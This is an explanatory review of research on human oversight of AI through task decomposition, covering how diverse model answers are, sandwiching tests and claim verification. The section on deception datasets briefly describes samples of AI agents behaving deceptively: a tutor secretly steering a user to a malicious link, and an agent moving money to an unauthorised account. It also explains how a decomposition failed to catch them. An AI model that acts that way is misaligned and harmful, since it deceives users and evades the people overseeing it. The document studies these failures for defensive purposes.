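A good score doesn't show that a model gives as wide a range of answers as the people it learned from. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes the general point that a model can match a demonstrator's reward without matching how often the demonstrator gives each answer. For example, when asked to name a Spanish-speaking country, a model that always says Peru scores as well as a person who names a different one each time.

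Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that the ideal result resembles updating a belief on new evidence. Training multiplies each answer's original odds by a factor that depends on its reward. If the factor in favour of A is 2, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 3, and A's share rises from 60% to 75%. If the original model remains the reference point, the shares stay there. In iterated training, however, the latest model may become the new reference point in each round. The odds then double every round, and A's share rises to 86% and then 92% in the next two rounds.

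He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, using a reward that goes to whichever answer wins a majority vote. They prove that the winning answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning and training keeps increasing its share. In the ideal limit, the different ways of reaching that answer keep their original proportions, so the model still uses varied methods but gives only one answer. This would be ideal for counting the divisors of 196, as long as the majority answer is nine. For the transit question, it would produce a model that gives many different arguments for one design and never recommends the other.

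## What experiments show about variety

Researchers have measured several of these effects in experiments on writing stories, generating research ideas and solving puzzles. None of these experiments used a tree of overseers or measured variety under iterated amplification, so designers of oversight systems have to reason by analogy from the results.

### Varying the plan

Zhang and colleagues, whose equation separates variety in plans from variety in wording, tested both of their automatic methods for writing outlines. The five tasks were short stories, poems, debating points, everyday questions, and a mixed set of questions with many valid answers. They collected 20 answers to each prompt, using GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3 and the small model Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.3-Chat then rated, from 1 to 10, how much each pair of answers differed and how good each answer was.

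Both methods consistently raised the ratings for variety. These are the results for Qwen3-4B when it wrote all its outlines in one batch:

| Task | Variety without outlines | Variety with outlines | Quality without outlines | Quality with outlines | Transmission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.55 |
| Mixed questions | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 0.51 |
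| Short stories | 1.9 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 0.46 |
| Debating points | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 0.57 |
| Poems | 2.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.24 |

Quality did not always rise; for GPT-5-mini's poems, it fell from 8.3 to 8.2 with batch outlines and to 7.9 when a program combined the options.

The table's last column gives the transmission score, the share of the plans' variety that reaches the answers. In the notation of the entropy identity, it is

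T = I(Y;Z|X) / H(Z|X)

The denominator is the entropy of the outlines. To estimate the numerator, Zhang and colleagues compared the probability the model gave an answer under its own outline with the average probability of the same answer under ten other outlines. If the outlines make no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero.

One rival method, in which the model writes a random string and then uses it as a seed, never scored above 0.006. A random string contains no information about what a story should include, so it does little to change the story the model writes. Raising the model's randomness setting also had little effect. On the stories, it raised Qwen3-4B's variety only from 1.9 to 2.2 and lowered its quality from 7.1 to 6.8.

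The poems had the lowest transmission score but the highest variety rating, so the score is more useful for comparing methods on one task than for predicting how varied the answers will look to a reader. As Zhang and colleagues made the outlines share more of their options, the answers became more alike. This is better evidence that the outlines caused the variety.

When asked for the single best first phone for a teenager, GPT-5-mini recommended the same Google phone in all 20 answers. With outlines, it recommended different phones from the viewpoints of a parent, a repair technician and a school IT administrator. As an outdoor coach, it chose a rugged phone with a thermal camera. These answers differ partly because they address different needs. An overseer could use them to find considerations that a single answer leaves out, but should not count them as votes on the original question.

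Varied plans can also help when only correct answers count. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), a model wrote observations about a programming problem, turned them into plans, and wrote programs from the plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4% of the problems in one attempt. With 200 attempts, it solved 60.6% using ordinary repeated sampling and 77.0% using the planning method. The gain was larger when the model's ideas were more diverse.

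Current models would score much higher, but the experiment is a useful early test of varying the plan instead of the wording. A problem counts as solved if any of the 200 programs works. Finding the working program requires tests, which an overseer comparing transit designs doesn't have.

### Groups that share their work

Even if the plans vary, the agents carrying them out may converge when they read each other's work. Chen and colleagues studied this with research proposals, mostly using copies of DeepSeek-V3. For each set-up, groups of agents held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, and each discussion produced one proposal.

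The experiments measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set. A set of ten proposals scores 1 if they are all the same and 10 if they have nothing in common. Five doctoral students also compared sets of proposals by eye, and their majority verdict matched the score in 87% of cases.

| Group | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers of equal rank | 8.08 |
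| A senior leader with junior colleagues | 6.93 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority narrows the range of ideas. Their scores support this only in part, because groups with a senior leader ranked second for variety, ahead of groups with no roles. In a separate test without a hierarchy, senior researchers produced more varied ideas than junior ones. Rank may not explain the whole difference in variety, because members of the junior groups wrote about 1,200 words per session, while a leader's colleagues wrote about 340.

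The transcripts give clearer evidence that an opening statement can anchor a discussion. In the leader-led groups, contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in the junior groups. A colleague began a turn with a phrase of agreement, such as "Building on", in about 61% of the leader-led sessions, while phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%.

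Adding agents produced almost no extra variety. The paper reports that the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 for groups of three to 0.47 for groups of seven, which means that the score itself rose only slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3.

The way agents communicated mattered more. Groups started with the most variety when members wrote down ideas before seeing anyone else's, and members kept criticising each other for longest when the group split into small, changing subgroups. Neither arrangement worked for every model. Subgroups reduced variety with OpenAI's o1-mini, and GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range whatever the arrangement.

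The groups differed less in quality than in variety. A model rated the junior groups' proposals 7.88 out of 10 and the interdisciplinary groups' proposals 8.50. A designer who wanted one good proposal might therefore prefer the interdisciplinary group, while one who wanted to see the alternatives would prefer the junior group.

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested whether AI models give better answers when they share their work. They used 11 tasks that a program could score, such as fitting circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. Some teams combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while others used copies of one model. On a scale from 0 to 1, debate raised the average score of single-model teams by 0.012 and lowered that of mixed teams by 0.078, compared with answering independently. Two other methods in which models revised each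 other's work also helped single-model teams slightly and hurt mixed teams.

According to the conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax*, the first round of interaction made solutions to open-ended tasks worse 57% of the time. The full paper bases this figure on only 30 runs, in which Gemini reviewed and revised its own solutions to two mathematical optimisation problems. The first round made the solution worse in 17 of them. The figure measures quality rather than variety, and it is little evidence about essays or policy questions.

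In the paper's experiments, merging answers appears to have caused the loss of variety. The average distance between solutions from mixed teams was 0.315 when the models worked independently, 0.312 when they debated, and 0.229 after another model combined their answers. On five of seven tasks, the combining model copied the best-scoring proposal at least 80% of the time. That is sensible when a program can identify the best proposal. If nobody can, the combining model may discard a better answer and leave no record of it.

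Ann and colleagues also tested a workflow in which one model split the task, others solved the parts, and an integrator combined the results. It did worst of all, scoring about 0.15 below independent answers. But many of these tasks are hard to split. In circle packing, the position of each circle limits where the others can go, so corners solved separately may not fit together.

Criticism helped more when an answer broke a definite rule. In one task, the models had to fill a bag with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. None of Gemini's runs with independent samples produced a valid answer, but 47% of its runs with review did. In another task, which required choosing numbers so that no three were evenly spaced, review raised the share of runs with a valid answer from zero to 73%.

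Mixed teams were less predictable. With debate, they produced valid answers in all ten runs on the bag task and in none on the number task. Teams of one model produced valid answers in two runs on the bag task and six on the number task. Ann and colleagues suggest that criticism works when the fault is easy to find, and an overweight bag is easier to spot than an evenly spaced triple. This explanation is incomplete, because Gemini's reviews of its own work helped more on the number task.

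### People working alone or in sequence

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) describes an older experiment with people that distinguishes the average answer from the best one. The workers were hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Some worked alone, and others saw what earlier workers had done.

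In one task, workers invented names for six fictional companies. Six workers in each condition suggested five names per company, and other workers rated the names from 1 to 10.

| | In sequence | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Variance of ratings | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Companies for which the method produced the best name | 2 | 4 |

Workers who saw earlier names produced better names on average, but the quality varied less, and people working alone produced more of the best names. For an online chat company, the first worker in the sequence used "chat" in all five names, and the next two workers did the same. The three corresponding workers who were alone used it in three of their 15 names. The experiment covered only six companies, so the count of best names is weak evidence, but the difference in variance was statistically significant.

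Working in sequence had a clearer advantage when workers described photographs. After six rounds, the descriptions scored an average of 7.9, compared with 7.4 for the best description by someone working alone. The descriptions written in sequence were also longer, which was enough to explain the difference. Descriptions can build up over rounds because a later worker can keep a correct detail and add another.

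A third task, reading blurred text, shows how an early mistake can mislead later workers. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." An early worker in the sequence misread part of it, later workers filled in words that fitted the misreading, and the text became "Please do ask about anything you need". After 16 workers, only 30% of the words were right, although several people working alone read the passage almost perfectly. Over all 12 passages, the two methods were about equally accurate.

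Little and colleagues suggest starting several sequences in parallel and then continuing the best one. In the transit case, two teams could each draft and revise a cost estimate before seeing the other's. If one team misread a construction contract, the other might avoid the same mistake.

### When isolation causes overlap

*Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (Cui, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that isolation had the opposite effect. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B on 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if humans could read minds. For each question, a model first listed 2 to 16 perspectives, such as ethics or politics. Every method then had to give one answer per perspective.

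One experiment compared a single model with teams of agents and gave each method the same perspectives. A single call that wrote all the answers produced the most variety by the Vendi score. Agents that answered one after another came second, and agents that answered separately in parallel came last. The prompts could not explain this difference. Earlier comparisons had often given varied roles to the team but only a generic prompt to the single model.

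The parallel agents often repeated each other because they could not see which ideas the others had already used. The variety of their answers usually rose sharply in the second round, when they saw the answers from the first. Sharing ideas within one call was also inexpensive. For 16 answers, the parallel agents cost about 8.5 times as much as the single call, and the agents working in sequence cost about 12 times as much.

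The results of Cui and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues partly because the two teams measured different things. Cui and colleagues measured differences among the answers produced in one session, while Chen and colleagues compared the final proposals from many sessions. If a model raises the same four objections to a transit design in every session (noise, flooding, cost and access), its answers vary within each session but not from one session to the next.

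The agents also had different jobs. In Cui's experiment, each agent only had to add an answer from its own perspective, so seeing the others' answers helped it avoid repetition. Chen's agents had to write a joint proposal, which gave them a reason to agree. Ann and colleagues' merging step likewise turned several solutions into one.

Some disagreement remains. Little's workers only had to add names of their own, but they still imitated the names they saw. The disagreement may come from a difference between people and models, or between the two measures, since Little and colleagues calculated the spread of the ratings rather than differences in meaning.

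In Zhang and colleagues' batch method, the model writes all the outlines together, so it can avoid repeating itself, and then writes each answer in a separate call. An overseer could similarly use one call to have a model propose four ways of splitting the transit question, then give each split to agents who can't see the other three.

### What training and formatting remove

Separate agents offer little variety if training has already taught the model to give one kind of answer. Karouzos and colleagues traced this through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used four measures of variety, covering wording, meaning and logical disagreement. The table shows how differences in meaning changed, as a percentage of the variety in the original model:

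| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on the written reasoning of two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's first-stage model and was then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. It lost more in the next stage and ended with slightly less variety than Think. Using more teachers may therefore delay the narrowing without preventing it.

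RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all its variety, but some of that variety consisted of mistakes. Its variants got between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems right in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers separately. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss of variety on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

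The loss of variety among correct answers also makes voting less useful. Two versions of the model had about the same accuracy on algebra, 49%, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the majority of 16 answers improved that version's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, voting made every version less accurate, because the answers tended to agree on the misconception.

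Think's answers lost the most variety, almost 80%, on tasks that included a set of questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which viewpoints had disappeared, because they measured how much the answers differed but not whose opinions the answers expressed. For the transit comparison, it would matter more which viewpoints disappeared than how much variety was lost.

Removing Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used after training cannot solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues' results seem more hopeful, because outlines made the answers of fully trained models much more varied. But an outline can only elicit answers the model can still produce, and someone has to think to ask for one.

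Iterated amplification trains the model on answers from one imitator of the overseer, which resembles training on very few teachers. It is reasonable to expect the model's answers to become somewhat less varied, although Karouzos's models learned from a different kind of data and the study did not include repeated rounds of training.

Formatting has a smaller effect. Programs that pass subtasks between models often request answers in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", with and without an instruction to reply in JSON. The study scored each answer in bits by how unusual it was among the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores about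 3.

The average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits when the models replied in JSON. On the request to pick any word, "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of answers. XML, another structured format, had a similar effect, but two others had no reliable effect overall. Asking for the answer in square brackets made answers more unusual.

"Collapse" is a strong word for a change of 0.22 bits, and only six models changed significantly when Parikh tested them individually. Each model's answers varied almost as much from one run to the next as before, but agreement between models increased. This matters to an overseer who uses models from several companies as separate checkers, because some of their agreement may come from the requested format. One-word answers are very different from judgements about transit, so the size of the effect on those judgements is unknown.

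### Keeping useful variety in an oversight tree

These results suggest that the overseer should start with several splits for parts of a task on which good answers can differ. In the transit case, one could start from the needs of different passengers, another from the ways the system might fail, and a third from its effects over 50 years. A planner, a residents' group and a model could each write one. Using several models is not enough by itself. On one of Ann and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer every time. Without that task, the estimated benefit of mixing models fell from 0.188 to 0.014.

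If the overseer uses four alternative splits for every question in a tree with four levels of splitting, the number of leaf tasks rises by a factor of 4⁴, or 256. Using four splits only for the top question multiplies it by four. An omission also does the most damage at the top, since a topic that no top-level question covers may never come up again.

Each group working on a split should write down its recommendation and main reasons before reading anyone else's, so that the first answers are independent. The groups can then exchange work to look for specific faults, such as a sum that leaves out maintenance. Reviewers should be able to name any fault they find, and the original answer should stay on file in case the revision is worse.

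The overseer should merge the splits late, after each has led to its own recommendation. A concern about flooding may then change one of the recommendations, and the overseer can see that it matters. If the overseer instead combines all the splits into one long list of questions at the start, the same concern becomes one item among dozens, and a summary may drop it.

The overseer should receive a record of dissent with the merged answer. Suppose three splits lead to design A, and the fourth leads to design B because A's main tunnel lies below the flood level. A vote would return only A, but a record containing the objection, the evidence for it and the split that produced it would let the overseer have an engineer check the tunnel. The overseer should give little weight to the three-to-one count if copies of the same model produced all four recommendations.

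None of these experiments tested a record of dissent, so the case for keeping one rests on how much merging removed in them. The record should give priority to objections that would change the decision if they were true, because the overseer will stop reading it if every run adds ten minor objections.

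## Testing a decomposition against the whole task

Splitting a task and answering the parts takes time, and recording dissent takes more. This is worthwhile only if overseers judge better with the split than they would by spending the same time on the whole task. To test this, researchers need tasks whose answers the overseers don't know but someone else does.

### Non-experts, experts and an equal budget

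*Sandwiching* tests an oversight method on tasks where a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the method to get reliable answers from the model, without asking the experts for help or reading anything they have written. The experts only check the results at the end. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the idea in 2021, gave the example of people without medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The non-experts stand in for future supervisors of models that know more than any expert, except that the non-experts can find out afterwards where they went wrong.

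In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a small first experiment of this kind, using ordinary chat instead of a split. People answered 57% of exam questions correctly alone and 75% after questioning a model, which scored at most 66% by itself. On questions about a long story, which they had only five minutes to search, they improved from 49% to 77%, while the model scored at most 67%. Some participants split the exam questions on their own, asking the model whether each possible answer was true or false and resetting the chat each time to see whether it contradicted itself. The figures come from only eight people, who also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do.

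Testing a split this way requires at least two groups of non-experts. One group judges each item using the split, and the other judges the same items whole, with the same amount of time, number of people per item and help from the model. Suppose a split produces nine subtasks that take two minutes each, and reading the combined answer takes four more. The comparison group should then have 22 minutes for the undivided item. If it has only five, any advantage of the split might come from the extra 17 minutes.

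Small differences between groups can reverse a result. In Shi and colleagues' initial data for one dataset, unassisted panels had about seven answers per question and assisted panels about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the assistance appeared harmful. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from people who worked with subtasks. This difference alone produced most of the apparent benefit of splitting. The team corrected both problems before publishing.

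Who writes the split also matters. An expert who chooses the subquestions is already helping the non-experts, as Ought's employees did when they wrote the arguments about film reviews. The test then measures how good that expert's split is, not what people could do without an expert.

Nobody knows the answer to the transit comparison, so testers would need substitutes. For example, they could ask non-experts to estimate costs from the plans for systems that cities built 20 years ago, then compare the estimates with the audited costs. This would test the branch on costs but not the overseer's choice between a cheaper system and one that serves more people.

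### Results on nine sets of questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a larger test of 1,886 items from nine datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered every item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer to each. More than 420 non-experts hired online also answered the items, without help from the researchers' system.

The researchers tried splitting only on 191 items where the model had low confidence in its answer. GPT-5-mini divided each item into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People had to answer any subtask rated below 0.8 and could change the model's answers to the others. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it wrote 8.86 subtasks per item and sent 20% of them to people. Only 59 of the participants worked on this part.

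The researchers used some of the 191 items to tune their system and reported results on the other 122. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of correct answers, with a panel's majority answer counting as one:

| Questions | Items | People alone | People with subtasks | Model alone | Change for people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | +25 |
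| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +18 |
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | +10 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −41.7 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | −2 |
| Deception by an AI assistant (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | −53 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | −6 |

The gains of 18 and 10 points each amount to two questions. The gain on stories is four questions, but people contributed almost nothing to it, because the model sent them only 0.5% of the subtasks. The final answers were right exactly as often as the model's own, so the split in effect replaced the people's judgement with the model's.

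The fact questions are better evidence that splitting can help. Answering them often requires using one fact to find another, such as finding the year of an event and then who started a job that year. The model sent almost half of the subtasks for these questions to people, who could search the web for each fact, and the two together did better than either alone.

The science questions often required people to consider several kinds of evidence together, such as a molecule's symmetry and its magnetic resonance spectrum. The one success was a chemical synthesis with a natural order of steps. On some of the failures, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked people nothing and was still wrong. The fall of 41.7 points may also be too large, because people's score without the split may have been inflated. The correct answer was always the first option, and people chose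 the first option more often on these questions than on others.

The researchers warn that the study was too small to detect its main result, an improvement of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. That figure comes from a different method, which chose between the model's answer and the people's on 952 items. They estimate the study's statistical power at 5.4%, meaning that a study of this size would detect a true improvement of 0.4 points only about once in 18 attempts. They also advise caution about the results for single datasets. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 350 questions per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70%, and no single-dataset result is based on more than 46.

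The study had no group that worked on the undivided task with equal resources. The closest comparison is a group that saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, each with a short explanation. That group got 47 of the 122 items right, compared with 36 for the group with subtasks. According to the paper's introduction, both kinds of help improved people's accuracy on these items, but according to its tables, only the two suggested answers did.

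### How the question about deception disappeared

In the three deception datasets, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In the detailed results, all 17 final answers were wrong, although the paper's introduction gives the effect of splitting as "+0pp", which sounds like no change.

In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. For this conversation, GPT-5-mini wrote ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another case, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks in either case was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

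The model had split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about the conversation. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that many of the final answers were not judgments of the assistant's behaviour.

The rule for involving people could not correct this. It assigned a subtask to people when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but the model's high confidence about weeds was justified. In the dataset with the unauthorised payment, people received only 2.3% of the subtasks. Confidence ratings cover only the questions that were asked, so they can't reveal a missing one. Here the fourth part of the assumption behind splitting fails, because the answers to the leaves don't settle the original question.

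The same fault appeared in a milder form in the logic puzzles. In some of them, the model translated each person's statement into symbols with complete confidence but wrote no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. The researchers suggest requiring every split to include the step that determines the answer. For deception, they suggest subtasks that check whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, instead of splitting it.

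### The follow-up study

In their October 2026 follow-up, Shi and colleagues had the decomposer, now Gemini, state the overall objective and explain why each subtask was relevant. They also measured confidence by having Gemini answer each subtask several times and checking how often the answers agreed.

The total failure on deception did not recur. On the dataset that includes secret payments, individual raters were 56.0% accurate without help and 68.6% accurate with subtasks. On a second deception dataset, they were 45.8% accurate without help and 47.9% accurate with subtasks, still no better than chance. The second study used different questions and a different model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from stating the objective.

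The panels' small overall gain with subtasks hides their loss on the questions that Gemini got wrong. Gemini alone was right on 63.4% of the questions, and on those the panels were 11.5 points more accurate with subtasks. Setting this against the 14.4-point loss on the rest gives the overall change:

0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 ≈ +2.0

On the datasets about secret payments and bias, the panels' accuracy with subtasks was the same as Gemini's. When they judged whether a household robot should carry out a detailed but unsafe plan, their accuracy was 89.7% without help and 84.9% with subtasks.

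One example shows how a split can steer a judge. A user worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art, and raters chose the better of two replies. All three unassisted raters chose the reply that the user had preferred. With subtasks, all three chose the other one, which was the wrong answer. Gemini had already filled in the subtask answers, including that that reply was more empathetic and better overall. The raters took 57 to 347 seconds with the subtasks and 27 to 80 seconds without them.

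The answer key can also be wrong. For the secret-payments dataset, both studies used records of agents with hidden goals. The earlier study labelled a record deceptive only if the agent achieved its hidden goal, so an agent that tried to steal money and failed could count as innocent, and a rater who noticed the attempt would then get no credit for it. Shi and colleagues found a record labelled innocent in which the agent had done what the model accused it of.

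### Whether the stated steps affect the answer

An overseer who reads a model's subquestions and answers also wants to know whether this reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its conclusion. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude.

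One study compared three ways for a model to answer a question. In the first, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step and then answered. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context, where it could see the original question throughout. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and combined the answers at the end.

To test faithfulness, the researchers planted mistakes in steps of the model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on those steps. They also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

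| | Ordinary steps | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after planted mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with misleading cues, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing subquestions made the model rely more on its stated steps, but it also became more vulnerable to misleading cues when it answered them all in a single context. Answering each one in a separate context reduced that problem, because a subquestion about a band's members, for example, doesn't have to repeat the user's guess at the final answer. Accuracy was about four points lower with separate contexts than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

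Even with separate contexts, about two thirds of the final answers did not change after a planted mistake. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer, but the model could also ignore its subanswers when combining them. Similarly, in the streaming example from 2026, the answer to one subquestion showed that the two replies shared much of their text. This was a reason not to prefer either one strongly, but it had no effect on the final choice.

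Faithful steps can still be wrong, and a model that relies on its subanswers will repeat their errors, as GPT-5-mini may have done on the science questions. Faithfulness helps an overseer find the error that led to a wrong answer, but it doesn't help if the steps leave out the question that matters, as they did in the gardening conversation.

### When splitting claims helps fact-checkers

Fact-checking provides many more tests, because researchers can compare verdicts on whole claims with verdicts on their parts. Suppose someone claims that a tram line opened in 2010, cost €200 million and cut traffic by a third. If only the third part is false, a model that judges the whole claim may accept it because most of the evidence supports it. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this error as a reason to split claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same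 error when its system left a claim with several parts unsplit.

Splitting the claim prevents the error only if the combining rule is right. A majority vote on the three parts would still accept the tram claim, whereas a rule that rejects any claim with a false part would not. *CREDENCE* describes its method as a majority vote in one place and as the stricter rule in another, so it is unclear which produced its results.

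Tests of whether splitting improves accuracy have given conflicting results. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts each and found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. It recommended against splitting until the method shows a clear benefit. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting raised its fact-checking system's score by 31.6%, but also found wrong verdicts caused by splitting a claim too finely or not finely enough. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), fixed splitting rules may work poorly when some claims contain many more facts than others.

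*Think Right, Not More* (2025), published a year after *QuanTemp*, found that splitting made verdicts on numerical claims worse. Some subquestions were about side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The model also made several attempts at each claim, which already led it to consider different aspects. This is a good reason to give the unsplit condition an equal budget, since extra attempts at the whole task may provide the same benefit as a split.

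Hu and colleagues examined these conflicts in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) and found that the outcome depends on how the split is defined and how evidence is matched to each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested the effect of evidence matching in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026). They split 399 rumours about news events into 1,169 smaller claims, and three annotators marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted each claim. A model then judged the original rumours.

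Splitting helped significantly when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the model received all the evidence again after every smaller claim, splitting did not improve the verdicts and often made them worse. The main comparison also gave the model the correct verdict on each smaller claim, so it shows the most that splitting could achieve. The benefit could disappear when a model had to produce those verdicts itself.

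Akhter and colleagues found that leaving a part undecided did less damage than judging it wrongly. An overseer of a leaf task should therefore be able to answer "I don't know", and the combining step should treat that answer as missing information, not as support for either side. Matching the evidence is harder to arrange. People did it by hand in this experiment, but in a real oversight tree a model would often choose the passages and could leave out the one that contradicts its answer.

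### A checklist before relying on a split

1. **Restate the original question at the top.** It should appear on every overseer's screen and in the combining step, and at least one subtask should ask it directly. Before anyone starts work, a tester can imagine that every subtask has a perfect answer and ask whether those answers would settle the original question. Ten perfect answers about gardening would not show whether the tutor was deceiving the user.

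2. **Plant known errors.** Testers should put false answers in some leaves and a faulty calculation in a combining step, and should remove an important subquestion from some splits. They should record the results for each kind of error separately, because overseers who catch false answers may still miss omissions. Catching all of 20 planted errors is encouraging but not conclusive, since overseers who normally miss 14% of such errors would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. Errors from a model that has learned to persuade people may also be harder to find than those a tester invents.

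3. **Compare independent splits.** Two decomposers should divide the task without seeing each other's work. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. Some such differences are harmless, but each one gives the overseer a place to look for an omission. Differences in the final answers are a stronger warning. In Shi and colleagues' study, three raters used subtasks to identify a Danish film director and arrived at three different wrong names, because each had started from a different fact supplied by Gemini. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two copies of one model may forget the same question.

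4. **Compare with the unsplit task.** Both groups need the same items, the same number of people per item, and the same amount of time and help from the model. Testers should report accuracy separately for items that the model gets right and items that it gets wrong. If the split helps only with the first kind, it makes people agree with the model more often without helping them catch its mistakes.
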